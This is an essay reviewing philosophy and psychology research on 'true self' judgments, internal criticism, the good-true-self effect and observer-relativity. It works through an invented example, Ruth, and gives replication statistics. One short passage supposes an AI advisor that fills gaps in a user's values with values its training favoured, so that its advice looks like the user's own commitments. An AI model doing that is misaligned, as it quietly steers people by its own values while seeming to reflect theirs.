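# Judging other people's true selves by one's own values

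## What a true self and an internal criticism are

People often talk as though each person had a true self, a deepest, most essential part that makes her who she is and that the rest of her may hide. The idea comes up mostly when someone is in conflict. In an invented example, Ruth sincerely says that obeying her parents comes first, but she also longs to become an architect, which they forbid. Some people who know her think that the longing is the real Ruth and that her upbringing laid the obedience on top. Others think that she is at bottom a devoted daughter and that her wish for the career is restlessness that will pass. They disagree about which attitude is "really her" even though they have all heard the same things from her.

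Ruth's friends also use these judgments when they argue with her. One tells her that nobody owes her parents this much. This is external criticism, because it applies a standard that Ruth may or may not share. Another friend tells her that, deep down, she doesn't believe her own stated view. This is internal criticism, because it appeals to Ruth's own values against that view. Internal criticism sounds more respectful, and may well be, but it depends on the friend being right about what Ruth values deep down.

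### The true self and the rest of the person

In the ordinary sense, the true self is what people take to be the deepest, most essential part of who someone is. The psychologists Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) gloss it as the "authentic" aspect of a person, the one that made them who they were. The words "take to be" matter here. The definition describes a belief, and it leaves open whether anything in the mind answers to that belief. Some psychologists have thought that something does. The therapist Carl Rogers held that a real self lies beneath each person's "false front". Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017), in *The True Self*, treat it instead as a piece of folk psychology, the everyday theory by which people make sense of one another, and ask how the belief works. (The same idea goes by many other names in the literature, among them "real self", "authentic self", "essential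 self" and "deep self".)

Much of social psychology treats a person's own thoughts, wishes and dispositions as the self, and the forces of the situation as outside it. This separates Ruth, who wants the career, from her parents, who forbid it, but it doesn't distinguish her conviction that she ought to obey from her longing to design buildings, because both are her own attitudes. Researchers need the separate concept of a true self to describe how her friends can accept that both attitudes are hers and still judge whether each belongs to who she really is.

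Strohminger and colleagues base their case on examples of this kind. An addict wants to stay sober and also wants the drug. Both desires belong to the addict, yet people tend to treat one as more authentic. In the musical *Grease*, the well-behaved Sandy appears at the end in black leather. This is certainly Sandy, but she is performing for her peers, so a viewer can sensibly deny that this is the "real" Sandy. If people can agree that a desire belongs to someone and still dispute whether it belongs to her true self, they are using two concepts. Strohminger and colleagues add that people use these concepts differently, since judgments about the true self lean towards what is moral and good in a way that judgments about the whole self do not.

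The whole self is everything about Ruth, including her body, her memories, her passing whims, her duty and her ambition. The surface self is narrower. In the experiments on this subject, it means the part of a person said to be learned from society or from others. It is as real as the true self, and Strohminger and colleagues prefer to describe what falls outside the true self as superficial or peripheral rather than false. This definition does little to settle which parts of Ruth belong to her surface self. Her parents taught her to obey, but she also learned to admire buildings, perhaps from a teacher or a book. An observer who puts only the obedience in the surface self must have used something besides the fact that she learned it.

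The true self is easy to confuse with personality and sincerity. Personality is how someone usually thinks, feels and acts. Ruth may be shy, tidy and quick to worry, and her friends could agree on all these traits while disagreeing about whether obedience or architecture reflects her true self. Sincerity is whether she means what she says. If Ruth praised obedience only when her parents were in the room, a frank talk might solve the puzzle. But she does mean it. An observer who says that obedience "isn't really her" can accept that she reports her attitude honestly and still claim that it is less central to who she is than she thinks.

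Philosophers' theories of the real self give different answers in cases like Ruth's. A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, discusses Mark Pierpont, a Christian who had homosexual urges and disapproved of them. On one view, the urges reveal who Pierpont is, whatever he thinks of them. On another, which the post ascribes to most philosophers, people are defined by what they value and endorse, so Pierpont's real self is the one that resists the urges. The first view would place Ruth's real self in her longing and the second in her obedience, since she says obedience comes first.

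A third answer, which the debate tends to overlook, is that the true self may itself be in conflict. Nothing in the ordinary idea of a true self guarantees that it is unified. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reprints a reply in which the writer Noah Millman bets that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the "real" him is the one in conflict, because the desire and the repression both come from him. Perhaps the real Ruth is likewise the one who wants both things and can't have them.

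Joshua Knobe, the philosopher who raised Pierpont's case, suggested instead that people who ask what someone really is are partly asking "what sorts of lives are really worth living". If he is right, Ruth's friends can agree about every fact of her psychology and still disagree about her true self, because they disagree about how a person should live.

### Criticism from inside and from outside

An external criticism is a claim that someone's moral view is mistaken by standards the person need not hold, while an internal criticism appeals to standards the person already holds. Ruth thinks it would be wrong for her to study architecture against her parents' wishes. An external critic might answer that she is mistaken because every adult has a right to choose her own work, whether or not Ruth has ever believed in such a right. Suppose that last year Ruth told a younger cousin, and meant it,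 that nobody should give up a talent to keep the peace at home. An internal critic can point out that this conflicts with her view of her own case, and can argue that her view is mistaken by her own standards.

The two critics reach the same conclusion, but their arguments would fail for different reasons. The internal criticism fails if Ruth never accepted the principle about gifts and was only trying to cheer the cousin up. The external criticism doesn't depend on what Ruth accepted, only on whether adults have this right.

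Most of the philosophical writing on this distinction concerns societies. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, excludes a friend's habit of arriving late from his subject unless the habit is part of a social custom. His example of an internal criticism concerns a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as protectors of human rights while its actions show no regard for them. The same structure applies fairly easily to a single person. It is simpler in one respect, because the members of a society may not share a standard, whereas with Ruth there is only one person to ask.

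Kauppinen (2002), in *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique*, separates two kinds of internal criticism. In one, which he calls simple internal critique, the critic compares what people openly profess with what they do. Internal criticism can therefore oppose Ruth's ambition as easily as support it. If she has secretly applied to a school of architecture, a critic can hold her to her own declared rule and tell her to withdraw the application.

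Kauppinen's other kind, reconstructive critique, appeals to standards that people follow without professing them. He imagines a Taliban recruit who is convinced that his religion prescribes beating a woman for being out at the wrong hour, but feels vaguely guilty when he does it. Even if his declared beliefs are consistent, a critic can begin from the guilt, which Kauppinen reads as the sign of an unspoken norm of respect for persons. Someone might argue with Ruth in the same way, starting from the resentment she feels when her brother leaves home to study. This method is more powerful because it reaches people whose professed views contain no contradiction, but it also leaves the critic far more room to interpret. Ruth's resentment could come from a belief that she too deserves to choose, from envy, or from annoyance at being left with the housework.

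### Why the inside looks like the better place to stand

If a critic tells Ruth that she has a right to choose her own work, she may reply "so what?". She may not believe in that right, and she may suspect that the critic has mistaken the customs of one social group for a moral truth. Kauppinen thinks internal criticism avoids these problems. An internal critic judges people by their own standards, so the worry that the critic's standards are partial does not arise. Internal criticism is also more likely to change what people do, because those who hold a standard already have some motivation to live up to it.

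*The Limits of Immanent Critique* (Fraser 2023) gives a more exact account of what any critic needs. She must first explain why some principles bind people and others don't. Fraser's example of a principle that doesn't, borrowed from Philippa Foot, is the rule of etiquette that an invitation in the third person requires an answer in the third person. The critic must then give some reason to think that her own principles are binding. Finally, if she wants to persuade anybody, she needs principles that her listeners are disposed to treat as reasons.

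An internal critic of Ruth meets the last of these requirements almost automatically, because Ruth already treats what she told her cousin as a reason. The second is also easier to meet, at least if the critic claims to know only what Ruth accepts and not what is right. The first still applies, because a standard isn't good just because Ruth holds it, and this method would find little to criticize in a person with consistently cruel standards. Fraser is pessimistic about immanent critique, a related but more ambitious method that tries to develop new standards out of contradictions in the old ones.

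The wish to avoid imposing values is strongest when the critic comes from another culture. Nussbaum and Sen (1987) considered this case in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, written for a United Nations University project on economic development. They wanted a way to criticise traditional values that would use resources inside the tradition and still be real criticism. Their model is Aristotle. In their main illustration, a doctor who has studied health in heaven, without ever meeting a patient, comes down to tell some old women that the crippling pain they complain of is health. They argue that the doctor cannot be right, because health does not exist apart from the lives of the creatures who have it.

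An ordinary doctor may still tell patients who think they are well that they are ill. But the doctor relies on a general idea of health that the patients share, and must be able to show them something that would convince them if they listened and understood. Nussbaum and Sen think ethical argument works the same way, by taking people's views seriously and helping them see more clearly which values are most central for them. On this account, an internal critic can tell Ruth that she is mistaken without claiming to know better than she does what a good life is in the abstract.

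### The need for a claim about depth

The difficulty, as Stahl observes, is that showing people that their actions don't fit their professed values leaves open whether they should change the actions or the values. Ruth faces the same choice between her two views. She can make them consistent by concluding either that she ought to study architecture or that she gave her cousin bad advice.

To conclude that Ruth is wrong about obedience because these two views clash, the critic also needs the premise that the principle about gifts has more authority for her than the duty to obey. A deeper commitment is a value that somebody says has more authority for a person than the judgment or conduct under criticism. Kauppinen calls the burden of establishing such a premise the Priority Challenge. A critic who appeals to one of a group's many norms has to show that the group's commitment to it is somehow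 more basic. Otherwise, the group could just as well drop that norm and keep the rest.

Sometimes a critic can meet the challenge in an ordinary way. Nussbaum and Sen point out that people hold some values only as means to others. Suppose a friend asks Ruth why obedience matters so much, and she answers that it keeps the family together. Then family unity has more authority than the obedience that serves it. If the career wouldn't break the family up, Ruth has a reason of her own to reconsider, and she can check each step of the argument herself.

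But suppose she says she values both obedience and the work for their own sake. Then "deeper" has to mean something else. It might mean the value she would keep after long reflection, the one her feelings reveal, or the one that expresses who she really is. Calling a value deeper in this last sense makes a claim about her true self.

A deeper commitment is different from a true self. Ruth might give honesty more authority than obedience or architecture without anybody thinking that honesty is what makes her Ruth. In conversation, though, people switch between the two ideas without noticing. Someone who tells Ruth "Deep down you want to build things" is describing her and also telling her which of her attitudes ought to give way.

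Nussbaum and Sen warn that it is hard to judge correctly what is central, using a culture rather than a person as their example. Scholars had long described Indian thought as essentially spiritual. A standard sourcebook of Indian philosophy includes long excerpts from the atheist and materialist Carvaka school but treats such departures from the spiritual as "relatively minor", although a fourteenth-century Indian survey of philosophical systems had devoted its whole first chapter to that school. Nussbaum and Sen attribute part of the distortion to Western observers who looked for contrasts with Europe. Those observers exaggerated how much other people differed from them, but observers can equally exaggerate the similarities. In both cases, they decide what is central according to their own interests and treat contrary evidence as marginal.

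Ruth's friends have much less to go on than the scholars had. A friend who values independence will naturally take Ruth's longing to be deeper than her obedience, and an aunt who values loyalty will naturally think the reverse. Each can then tell Ruth in good faith that she is going against what she most deeply values. Experiments suggest that people do attribute to one another's true selves what they themselves think good. If so, it is unclear whether the friend is applying Ruth's standard or the friend's own. Stahl finds an early version of this worry in Hegel, who wrote that when critics judge a form of knowledge by what they merely assert to be its essence, the criterion "would lie within ourselves", and what they judge need not recognise it.

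The same question arises for AI systems that infer people's values from what they have said and chosen, and use those values to advise them. If such a system fills gaps in its picture of Ruth's values with values its training favoured, Ruth may mistake its advice for a reminder of her own commitments.

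## Evidence that people see others' true selves as good

In most experiments on this subject, people read a few sentences about an invented stranger who moves from one behaviour or belief to another, then say how far the change reflects who that person is deep down. Psychologists have used these stories, called change vignettes, to look for the good-true-self effect, which is the tendency to see morally good changes or traits as closer to a person's true self than bad ones.

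### How a change vignette works

A widely used set of vignettes comes from *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014), and later researchers have changed it little. In each story, readers first learn that the character is "different from you in almost every way", with another occupation and other preferences, presumably so that they don't picture themselves. They then learn that the character used to do one thing and now does another.

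Some readers are told that one character, Omar, used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Others are told the reverse. Both groups have the same evidence about him apart from the order, and no information about which behaviour is really his.

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) reused this item and printed its two questions in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*. The first is a forced choice about "what aspect of Omar's personality caused him to treat ethnic minorities with respect". Readers can choose his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither, and they have space to explain. The second asks readers to rate, from 1 to 9, how far Omar is being true to the deepest aspects of his being now that he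 treats minorities with respect.

The forced-choice question is about what caused Omar to change, while the rating is about whether his present behaviour fits him. If he had switched from a Mac to a PC, a reader could reasonably say that nothing deep in him caused the switch, and also that the switch didn't go against anything deep in him.

Each reader gets twelve stories. Four describe a change for the better, four a change for the worse and four a change with no obvious moral direction, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. The moral stories cover eight topics, including alcoholism, business practices, a father and a police officer. No reader sees both versions of the same story.

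### The 2014 study and its replication

Newman and colleagues gave the vignettes to 130 people online in their first study. In the forced choice, participants attributed more of the good changes than the bad ones to the true self, and they also gave the good changes higher ratings. The effects were very large. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers explained by the kind of change after setting aside other factors in the design, was .39 for the forced choice and .33 for the ratings. The sample was small, so these estimates were imprecise. The 95% interval for the forced choice ran from .25 to .51.

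Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, suspected that these figures were too high. In 2022 they repeated the study with 803 US adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. They removed names and most signs of gender and ethnicity from the stories (the "deadbeat father" became a parent) but otherwise kept the stories and questions close to the originals. The same participants also answered a second set of vignettes from the 2014 paper, about political differences between observers.

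The replication was a Registered Report, a format in which reviewers assess the hypotheses, materials and planned analyses before researchers collect data. In *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, the editor's recommendation for the paper, Chambers (2025) confirms that Lee and Feldman generated none of the data until the plan had been accepted in principle. This matters because the study used eight moral stories and several ways of scoring them. Without a plan reviewed in advance, a researcher could look at the answers and then drop a story that didn't support the hypothesis, or report only the question that did.

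One reviewer still objected to Lee and Feldman's plan to exclude careless participants and those with weak English only if the hypotheses failed. The reviewer thought the reasons for excluding people shouldn't depend on the results. Lee and Feldman ran the analysis with these exclusions as an extra, and the findings didn't change.

They also asked readers to rate how much each change reflected the true self and the surface self, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each. The average ratings were as follows.

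| Measure | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes credited to the true self, out of four | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Being true to one's deepest aspects, 1 to 9 | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Change reflects the true self, 0 to 100 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Change reflects the surface self, 0 to 100 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

On every question about the true self, participants linked it more to good changes than to bad ones. Partial eta squared was smaller than in 2014, at .20 against .39 for the forced choice and .22 against .33 for the ratings, but it compares all three kinds of change at once. Cohen's d measures only the gap between good and bad, in standard deviations. Lee and Feldman report higher values than the original ones, 0.62 against 0.53 for the forced choice and 1.24 against 0.56 for the ratings. (Dividing the gap between their published means by the spread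 of the answers gives about 0.44 and 0.93, lower than they report but still substantial.) So there is clearly an effect, but it's hard to say whether it is smaller than in 2014.

FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2014 paper, and a successful one. The entry does not count looser repetitions, such as the one by De Freitas and colleagues.

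### Bad and neutral changes

Readers attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, but also just over half of the bad ones. When Omar starts to mistreat people, for example, many readers think that this is who he is. The answers therefore don't support the conclusion that people think only the good in someone is real.

The ranking of neutral changes depended on the question. In the forced choice, readers attributed bad changes to the true self more often than neutral ones, but in the ratings they put bad changes below neutral ones. The difference between the two questions probably explains this. A man who becomes cruel seems to have changed for a deeper reason than one who changes his computer, so the true self looks like a better explanation of the cruelty. But cruelty can also look like a betrayal of his true self in a way that changing computers can't.

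Responses to the neutral stories also varied. By a calculation from Lee and Feldman's counts, 17% of readers credited the true self when someone switched to a Mac. 60% did when someone changed from the city to the country, but only 33% did when the change went the other way. The gap between those two directions is wider than the gap for several of the moral stories, although readers saw almost nothing moral in either change. People seem to have ideas about which tastes belong to the true self that don't come from morality, or at least not from anything they would call morality.

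Lee and Feldman expected the surface self to show the opposite pattern, with higher scores for bad changes. When readers had to choose between the two selves, they picked the surface self more often for most of the bad changes than for the corresponding good ones. But when they could rate each self separately, they gave the surface self about the same score for good changes (47.4) as for bad ones (47.6).

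This casts doubt on the forced choice, whose wording implies that nothing learned can belong to the true self. Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms. Readers who thought a good change fitted those norms well tended to give it slightly higher true-self ratings (a correlation of .15). Lee and Feldman raise the possibility that people see the true self as the part of a person that is in line with society. They suggest that future studies describe the surface self as shallow or peripheral, without mentioning learning.

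### Differences between the stories

The results also varied widely between stories, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the percentages come from Lee and Feldman's counts. The fourth column gives the difference between the good and bad versions in the 1-to-9 ratings, as Cohen's d. The last column gives the difference between the two versions in readers' ratings of how morally good or bad each change was, from −100 to 100.

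| Topic | True self, good change | True self, bad change | Gap in ratings (d) | Moral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% | 1.15 | 118 |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% | 1.01 | 164 |
| Police officer | 79% | 50% | 0.94 | 164 |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% | 0.88 | 156 |
| Parent | 72% | 63% | 0.72 | 159 |
| Ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% | 0.56 | 161 |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% | 0.28 | 152 |
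| Boss | 44% | 59% | 0.20 | 150 |

In the forced choice, the boss story reversed the usual pattern. When the boss changed for the better, 180 readers attributed the change to the boss's true self, compared with 233 when the boss changed for the worse. The story about a romantic partner showed no reliable difference in the forced choice, as in 2014. In the ratings, both stories followed the usual pattern, but weakly.

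Readers had no doubt about which version of the boss story was the good one, so moral uncertainty can't explain the reversal. A likelier reason is that improvements at work often have an outside cause. A boss who starts treating people better may have received complaints or taken a training course, and "learned from society or others" describes that kind of change fairly well.

The alcoholism story is the exception at the other end, with the largest gap in the ratings even though readers saw less moral difference between its two versions than in any other story. If only the moral quality of a change mattered, this story should have produced one of the smaller gaps. Many people think of addiction as something that takes a person over, so they may deny that the drinking is "really him." The good-true-self effect may therefore depend on both moral approval and ordinary beliefs about what causes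 a particular kind of change, but eight stories are too few to separate the two.

The design also adds some noise, because each reader got one of two fixed sets of stories and the effect was stronger in one set than in the other. Lee and Feldman thought this arrangement worse than full randomisation but kept it to replicate the original study closely. Some participants complained that the changes were abrupt and that the stories didn't mention the characters' motives. The missing motives seriously limit how well the results apply to Ruth, because her friends know a good deal about why she wants what she wants. We can't tell from these vignettes how much of the effect would remain if readers knew the characters' motives.

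### Asking people directly

At the end of the survey, Lee and Feldman asked directly how good and how bad people's true selves are, in two separate questions answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated their own true self at 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad. For the average person's true self, the ratings were 71.8 and 27.2.

So people do hold the general belief that the vignettes were meant to uncover, and they hold it more strongly about themselves. Strohminger and colleagues had called the tendency to see the true self as good "actor-observer invariant", meaning that it doesn't depend on whether people are judging themselves or somebody else. The direction is the same in both cases, but participants placed 68 points between good and bad for themselves and only 45 for the average person. Some of the difference may be ordinary self-flattery, which affects many other judgments people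 make about themselves.

The two questions allowed participants to rate a true self as both very good and very bad, or as neither, but on average they treated good and bad as shares of a whole, since each pair of ratings adds up to nearly 100. They rated the average person's true self as about a quarter bad, so they did not see everyone as purely good underneath.

Lee and Feldman suggest that a short scale of this kind could be useful in future research, because the vignettes are long and confuse some people. But the two methods agree only loosely, so someone's general opinion of human nature would tell us rather little about what they will say of Ruth. People who thought better of the average true self gave somewhat higher ratings to good changes (a correlation of .28) and somewhat lower ratings to bad changes (−.13).

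### Moral traits and good traits

The effect is easy to confuse with another finding, that people treat moral traits as the most important part of anyone's identity. The best-known evidence for that finding comes from Strohminger and Nichols (2014). According to Heiphetz and colleagues, adults in these studies imagined that another person's traits had changed and said how much this changed the person. De Freitas and colleagues report that, in work using this technique, people tie identity more closely to moral traits than to personality, memory, perception or preferences. FORRT's *The essential moral self* records one successful replication of the 2014 paper, by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

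Support also comes from real cases. Christy and colleagues (2016) describe a survey of the friends and relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For all three diseases, change in the patient's moral character best predicted how much respondents felt the patient had become a different person. The respondents had watched someone they knew well over a long time, which makes the result more convincing than one from another online questionnaire.

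But none of this shows that the important moral traits are good ones. Someone could think that a tyrant's cruelty is the most essential thing about him and that he'd be somebody else without it. This view fits the claim that moral traits matter most but contradicts the claim that people are good deep down. Ruth's aunt and friend could likewise agree that Ruth's moral character makes her who she is, even if one of them thinks she is selfish at the core.

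In Lee and Feldman's forced choice, readers credited the true self most with good changes, then with bad ones, and least with neutral ones. This order is what one would expect if both the importance of morality and a tendency to see the true self as good were at work. The importance of morality alone would not explain why good changes ranked above bad ones, and the tendency to see the true self as good would not explain why bad changes ranked above neutral ones. De Freitas and colleagues also cite a study by Tobia (2016) that connects the two patterns, in which people tied identity more to morally good traits than to morally bad ones.

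### Misanthropes and disliked groups

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the effect just reflects the optimism of the people who take part in such studies. They had 280 Americans fill in a questionnaire on how much they distrust other people. Each participant also read six vignettes about characters who all changed for the better or all changed for the worse. Some participants rated how true each character was now being to himself, and the rest rated how likely he was to go back to his old ways.

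Misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed character would relapse, but their misanthropy had no detectable effect on their judgments of the true self. Even those who scored above 5 on the seven-point misanthropy scale gave good changes an average true-self rating of 5.92, compared with 4.10 for bad changes. They apparently expected people to behave badly but still thought that bad behaviour reflected the true self less than good behaviour did.

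A second study, again with 280 people, avoided the phrase "true self". Participants read about a hired killer or a robber who decides on one course of action but then gives in to a bad impulse or to his conscience. They rated whether giving in showed weakness of will, a judgment that earlier research had linked to beliefs about the true self. People tend to see much more weakness in giving in to a bad impulse than in giving in to conscience. The most misanthropic participants made this distinction too, with average ratings of 6.31 for the bad impulse and 2.46 for conscience on a seven-point scale.

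These results are evidence against the idea that the effect is a by-product of a positive outlook, though the groups of strong misanthropes were small (39 people in the first study and 29 in the second). Most of the questionnaire's statements are also about trust, such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Someone can agree with that and still think that people are decent but weak. People who believe that humans are bad underneath would be a harder test, but the scale wasn't designed to identify them.

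The effect seems to extend to disliked groups. *Pacific Standard* reported on research by two Harvard psychologists, who found that people think worse of outsiders than of their own group but regard neither as "rotten to the core" (Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions*). According to De Freitas and colleagues, people may attribute an unpleasant essence to a group as a category, such as Arab immigrants, and still attribute a good one to a named individual in that group.

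### Other countries

The same team gave all twelve vignettes to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. They chose the last three countries because researchers usually describe their cultures as interdependent, meaning that people there think of the self more in terms of its relationships. To check this, they asked participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am" and counted how many answers were about relationships and how many were about private attributes. The Americans gave the most independent descriptions and the Russians the most interdependent.

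The researchers had 551 participants after excluding those who failed an attention check. In all four countries, people credited the true self with good changes more than with bad or neutral ones, and gave good changes higher ratings. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ reliably between countries in either format.

Countries differed in how often participants attributed good changes to the true self. Out of four good changes, Americans attributed an average of 2.51 to the true self, Russians 2.15, Singaporeans 1.77 and Colombians 1.68. Participants in Colombia and Singapore therefore attributed most good changes to the surface self or to neither, though they were still more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self.

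Besides culture, the samples differed in age and in where participants were recruited. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 36, while the others came from public universities and were in their early or middle twenties on average. In Singapore, the attention check removed 68 of the 170 participants.

A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the review by Strohminger and colleagues, argues that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to be useful. Replying to critics in the same discussion, Strohminger defends the modest claim that the true self appears across several cultures with very different notions of selfhood, and concedes that more data are needed to establish how strong the pattern is. One reason for caution is that the questionnaire gave participants the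 idea of a true self, along with a definition. Participants in Singapore used the idea much as Americans do, but they may not have raised it themselves.

### Children

Young children should show less of the effect if it depends on long exposure to adult ideas about authenticity, but the developmental evidence is more limited than the evidence from adults. Lee and Feldman cite Heiphetz (2019), who studied children and adults, for the view that people of different ages see their true selves as morally good. They also describe a study by Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2020), similar in design to the first 2014 experiment, that found participants across age groups tended to see the true self as moral.

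Lefebvre and Krettenauer also compared moral changes with changes in convention and in personal preference, and people saw the true self more in the moral changes. That comparison bears on whether morality is important to identity, but a child who thought naughty people were naughty deep down could show the same pattern. Only comparing good changes with bad ones tests whether children expect the true self to be good.

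## Evidence that "good" means good by the observer's own values

We can't tell from the stories about drinking, terrorism and mistreatment whose idea of goodness readers were using. Almost everybody thinks it better to respect ethnic minorities than to mistreat them, so a reader who judged Omar by her own values would give the same answer as one who judged him by society's values. But Ruth's friend and her aunt would disagree about which of two changes in Ruth was the good one.

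Observer-relativity is the finding that what people assign to someone's true self varies with their own moral views. To test for it, researchers need examples of changes in a person that some readers welcome and others regret. Newman and colleagues took their examples from American politics.

### Eight political changes

The second study had 201 participants, recruited online, who had to describe themselves as either liberal or conservative. Each read eight vignettes about a person who changes. The researchers expected conservatives to favour four of the changes: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from being unpatriotic to being patriotic. They expected liberals to favour the other four, in which someone who denied global warming comes to support the environment, a sexist comes to believe in equality, a greedy person becomes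 generous, and someone who used to vandalise abortion clinics stops.

This time readers said how far they agreed with a statement about where the change came from, instead of choosing between a true self and a surface self. In Lee and Feldman's later wording, the statement was that at the person's very essence "there was always something deep within them calling them to" the new behaviour or belief, and that this true self then emerged.

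Liberals and conservatives each agreed more strongly with the statement when the change was toward their own political views. If all the readers had used one standard, both groups should have ranked the two sets of changes alike. The difference was small, though. The interaction, which measures how much the gap between the two sets of changes depended on who was judging, had a partial eta squared of .04, with a 95% interval from .00 to .11. The first study's figures were at least eight times as large. So in 2014 the evidence that people see the true self as good was far stronger than the evidence that they go by their own idea of good.

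Lee and Feldman also recalculated one comparison from the original paper's published test statistic and got a p-value of .007, not the reported .04. The published averages seemed to imply weaker effects than the paper reported. Lee and Feldman thought these discrepancies were minor, but they couldn't trace them without the raw data.

### The replication

Lee and Feldman replicated the first study with the same eight changes. They let participants call themselves "independent" or "other" so that nobody had to pick a side, and they replaced the original slider with a nine-point scale. A higher rating in the table means stronger agreement that the change came from the person's true self.

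| Observers | Number | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 414 | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative | 218 | 5.57 | 6.63 |
| Independent | 160 | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Other | 11 | 5.39 | 5.11 |

(Lee and Feldman's running text has the conservatives' two averages the wrong way round. The figures here come from their table of results, and only these fit the average for the whole sample.)

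The interaction had a partial eta squared of .35 (interval .29 to .41). Liberals and conservatives again showed opposite patterns, while independents hardly distinguished between the two sets of changes.

Partial eta squared is built from squared differences, so the rise from .04 to .35 exaggerates the increase. The increase is still large in standard deviations, with the gap between liberal and conservative changes growing from 0.19 to 0.83 among liberals and from 0.31 to 0.72 among conservatives. The intervals for the two interactions are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

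The new answer options probably explain some of the increase, but they can't explain much of it. In 2014 people with no strong politics had to pick a side, and their middling answers would have diluted the contrast. If Lee and Feldman had forced their 160 independents to choose, and half had gone each way, I roughly calculate from the averages above that the contrast between the camps would have shrunk by only about a fifth.

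The presentation may have mattered more. In *Reply to decision letter #174*, their published answer to the first round of reviews, Lee and Feldman explain that they highlighted the direction of each change and described it in larger type. They also asked readers, immediately after the vignettes, whether each change was more liberal or more conservative. If that question followed every story, as their description suggests, readers would have known by the second or third that the study was about politics. Americans may also have moved further apart on these subjects between the two studies.

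One reviewer, Sergio Barbosa, worried that people who had declared their politics at the start might answer to stay consistent. Lee and Feldman reply in *Reply to decision letter #372* that participants stated their politics only at the end, which rules this out. The direction of the result therefore looks secure, as two separate samples show it. Its size is much less certain and may depend a good deal on how obvious a story's politics are.

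Conservatives on average rated liberal changes above the midpoint of the scale, and liberals rated conservative changes only just below it, so neither group treated the other side's changes as plainly foreign to the person. This evidence suggests that Ruth's aunt would not flatly deny that the wish to be an architect comes from somewhere deep in Ruth, though she would more readily say so of Ruth's obedience.

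### From extremely conservative to extremely liberal

Lee and Feldman also asked participants to place themselves on a seven-point political scale, which shows how the ratings change by degrees.

| Observers | Number | Conservative changes | Liberal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely conservative | 46 | 7.03 | 5.54 |
| Very conservative | 96 | 6.81 | 5.57 |
| Somewhat conservative | 101 | 6.09 | 5.58 |
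| Centre | 122 | 5.65 | 5.81 |
| Somewhat liberal | 145 | 5.30 | 6.02 |
| Very liberal | 190 | 4.89 | 6.05 |
| Extremely liberal | 103 | 4.34 | 6.22 |

At every step from the most conservative observers to the most liberal, ratings of conservative changes fall and ratings of liberal changes rise. This pattern supports observer-relativity. Even people who were only somewhat conservative or somewhat liberal favoured their own side, so the result did not come just from a few people at the extremes.

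Ratings of conservative changes drop by 2.69 points between the ends of the scale, whereas ratings of liberal changes rise by only 0.68. Extremely conservative readers were nearly as willing as centrists to say that a liberal change came from the true self, but extremely liberal readers were much less willing than centrists to say this of a conservative change.

### Why the liberal changes divided readers less

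The simplest explanation is that nearly everyone considers some of the "liberal" changes good. Conservatives don't generally admire greed. Someone who opposes abortion can also think it wrong to vandalise a clinic, and may be glad when the vandal stops. If conservative readers approved of these changes almost as much as liberal readers did, then observer-relativity itself predicts that the two groups would rate them alike. Liberals and conservatives agree less about the "conservative" changes. Many liberals see nothing good in a gay person becoming heterosexual or an atheist becoming religious.

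Another of Lee and Feldman's results fits this explanation. Participants who thought that the average person's true self is good gave somewhat higher ratings to liberal changes (a correlation of .19), but their ratings of conservative changes were hardly any higher (.05, too small to distinguish from zero). However, liberals made up half of this sample and conservatives only about a quarter, so the "good" that most participants had in mind would lean towards liberal values anyway.

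A more mundane explanation fits the averages just as well. Conservatives gave higher ratings overall (6.10, against 5.50 for liberals), as in the original study. Suppose that conservatives rate every change 0.60 points higher than liberals do, and that agreeing with a change raises a camp's rating by 1.14 points relative to the other camp's. On the conservative changes, the two effects add up, so conservatives' ratings should be 1.74 points higher than liberals'. On the liberal changes, the effects oppose each other, so liberals' ratings should be 0.54 points higher. These are exactly the differences in the first table.

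If this is what happened, people's values mattered equally for both sets of stories, and a general habit of answering hid about half of the effect in the liberal ones. The habit might come from the question's wording, since conservatives may be more comfortable than liberals with talk of something deep within a person calling to him. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to ask liberals and conservatives the same question about changes with no political content, such as a switch from cats to dogs. Lee and Feldman's participants read stories about cats and dogs but answered different questions about them.

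Which explanation is right affects how far the results apply to other disagreements. If the liberal stories divided readers less because everybody liked the outcomes, observers will tend to agree about a person's true self except where their values differ. Ruth's friend and aunt would agree about most of her character, but not about the one thing in dispute. On the other explanation, the friend and the aunt would each favour their own values to the same degree in every judgment, and some of this would be hard to see.

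### Approval, loyalty and beliefs about causes

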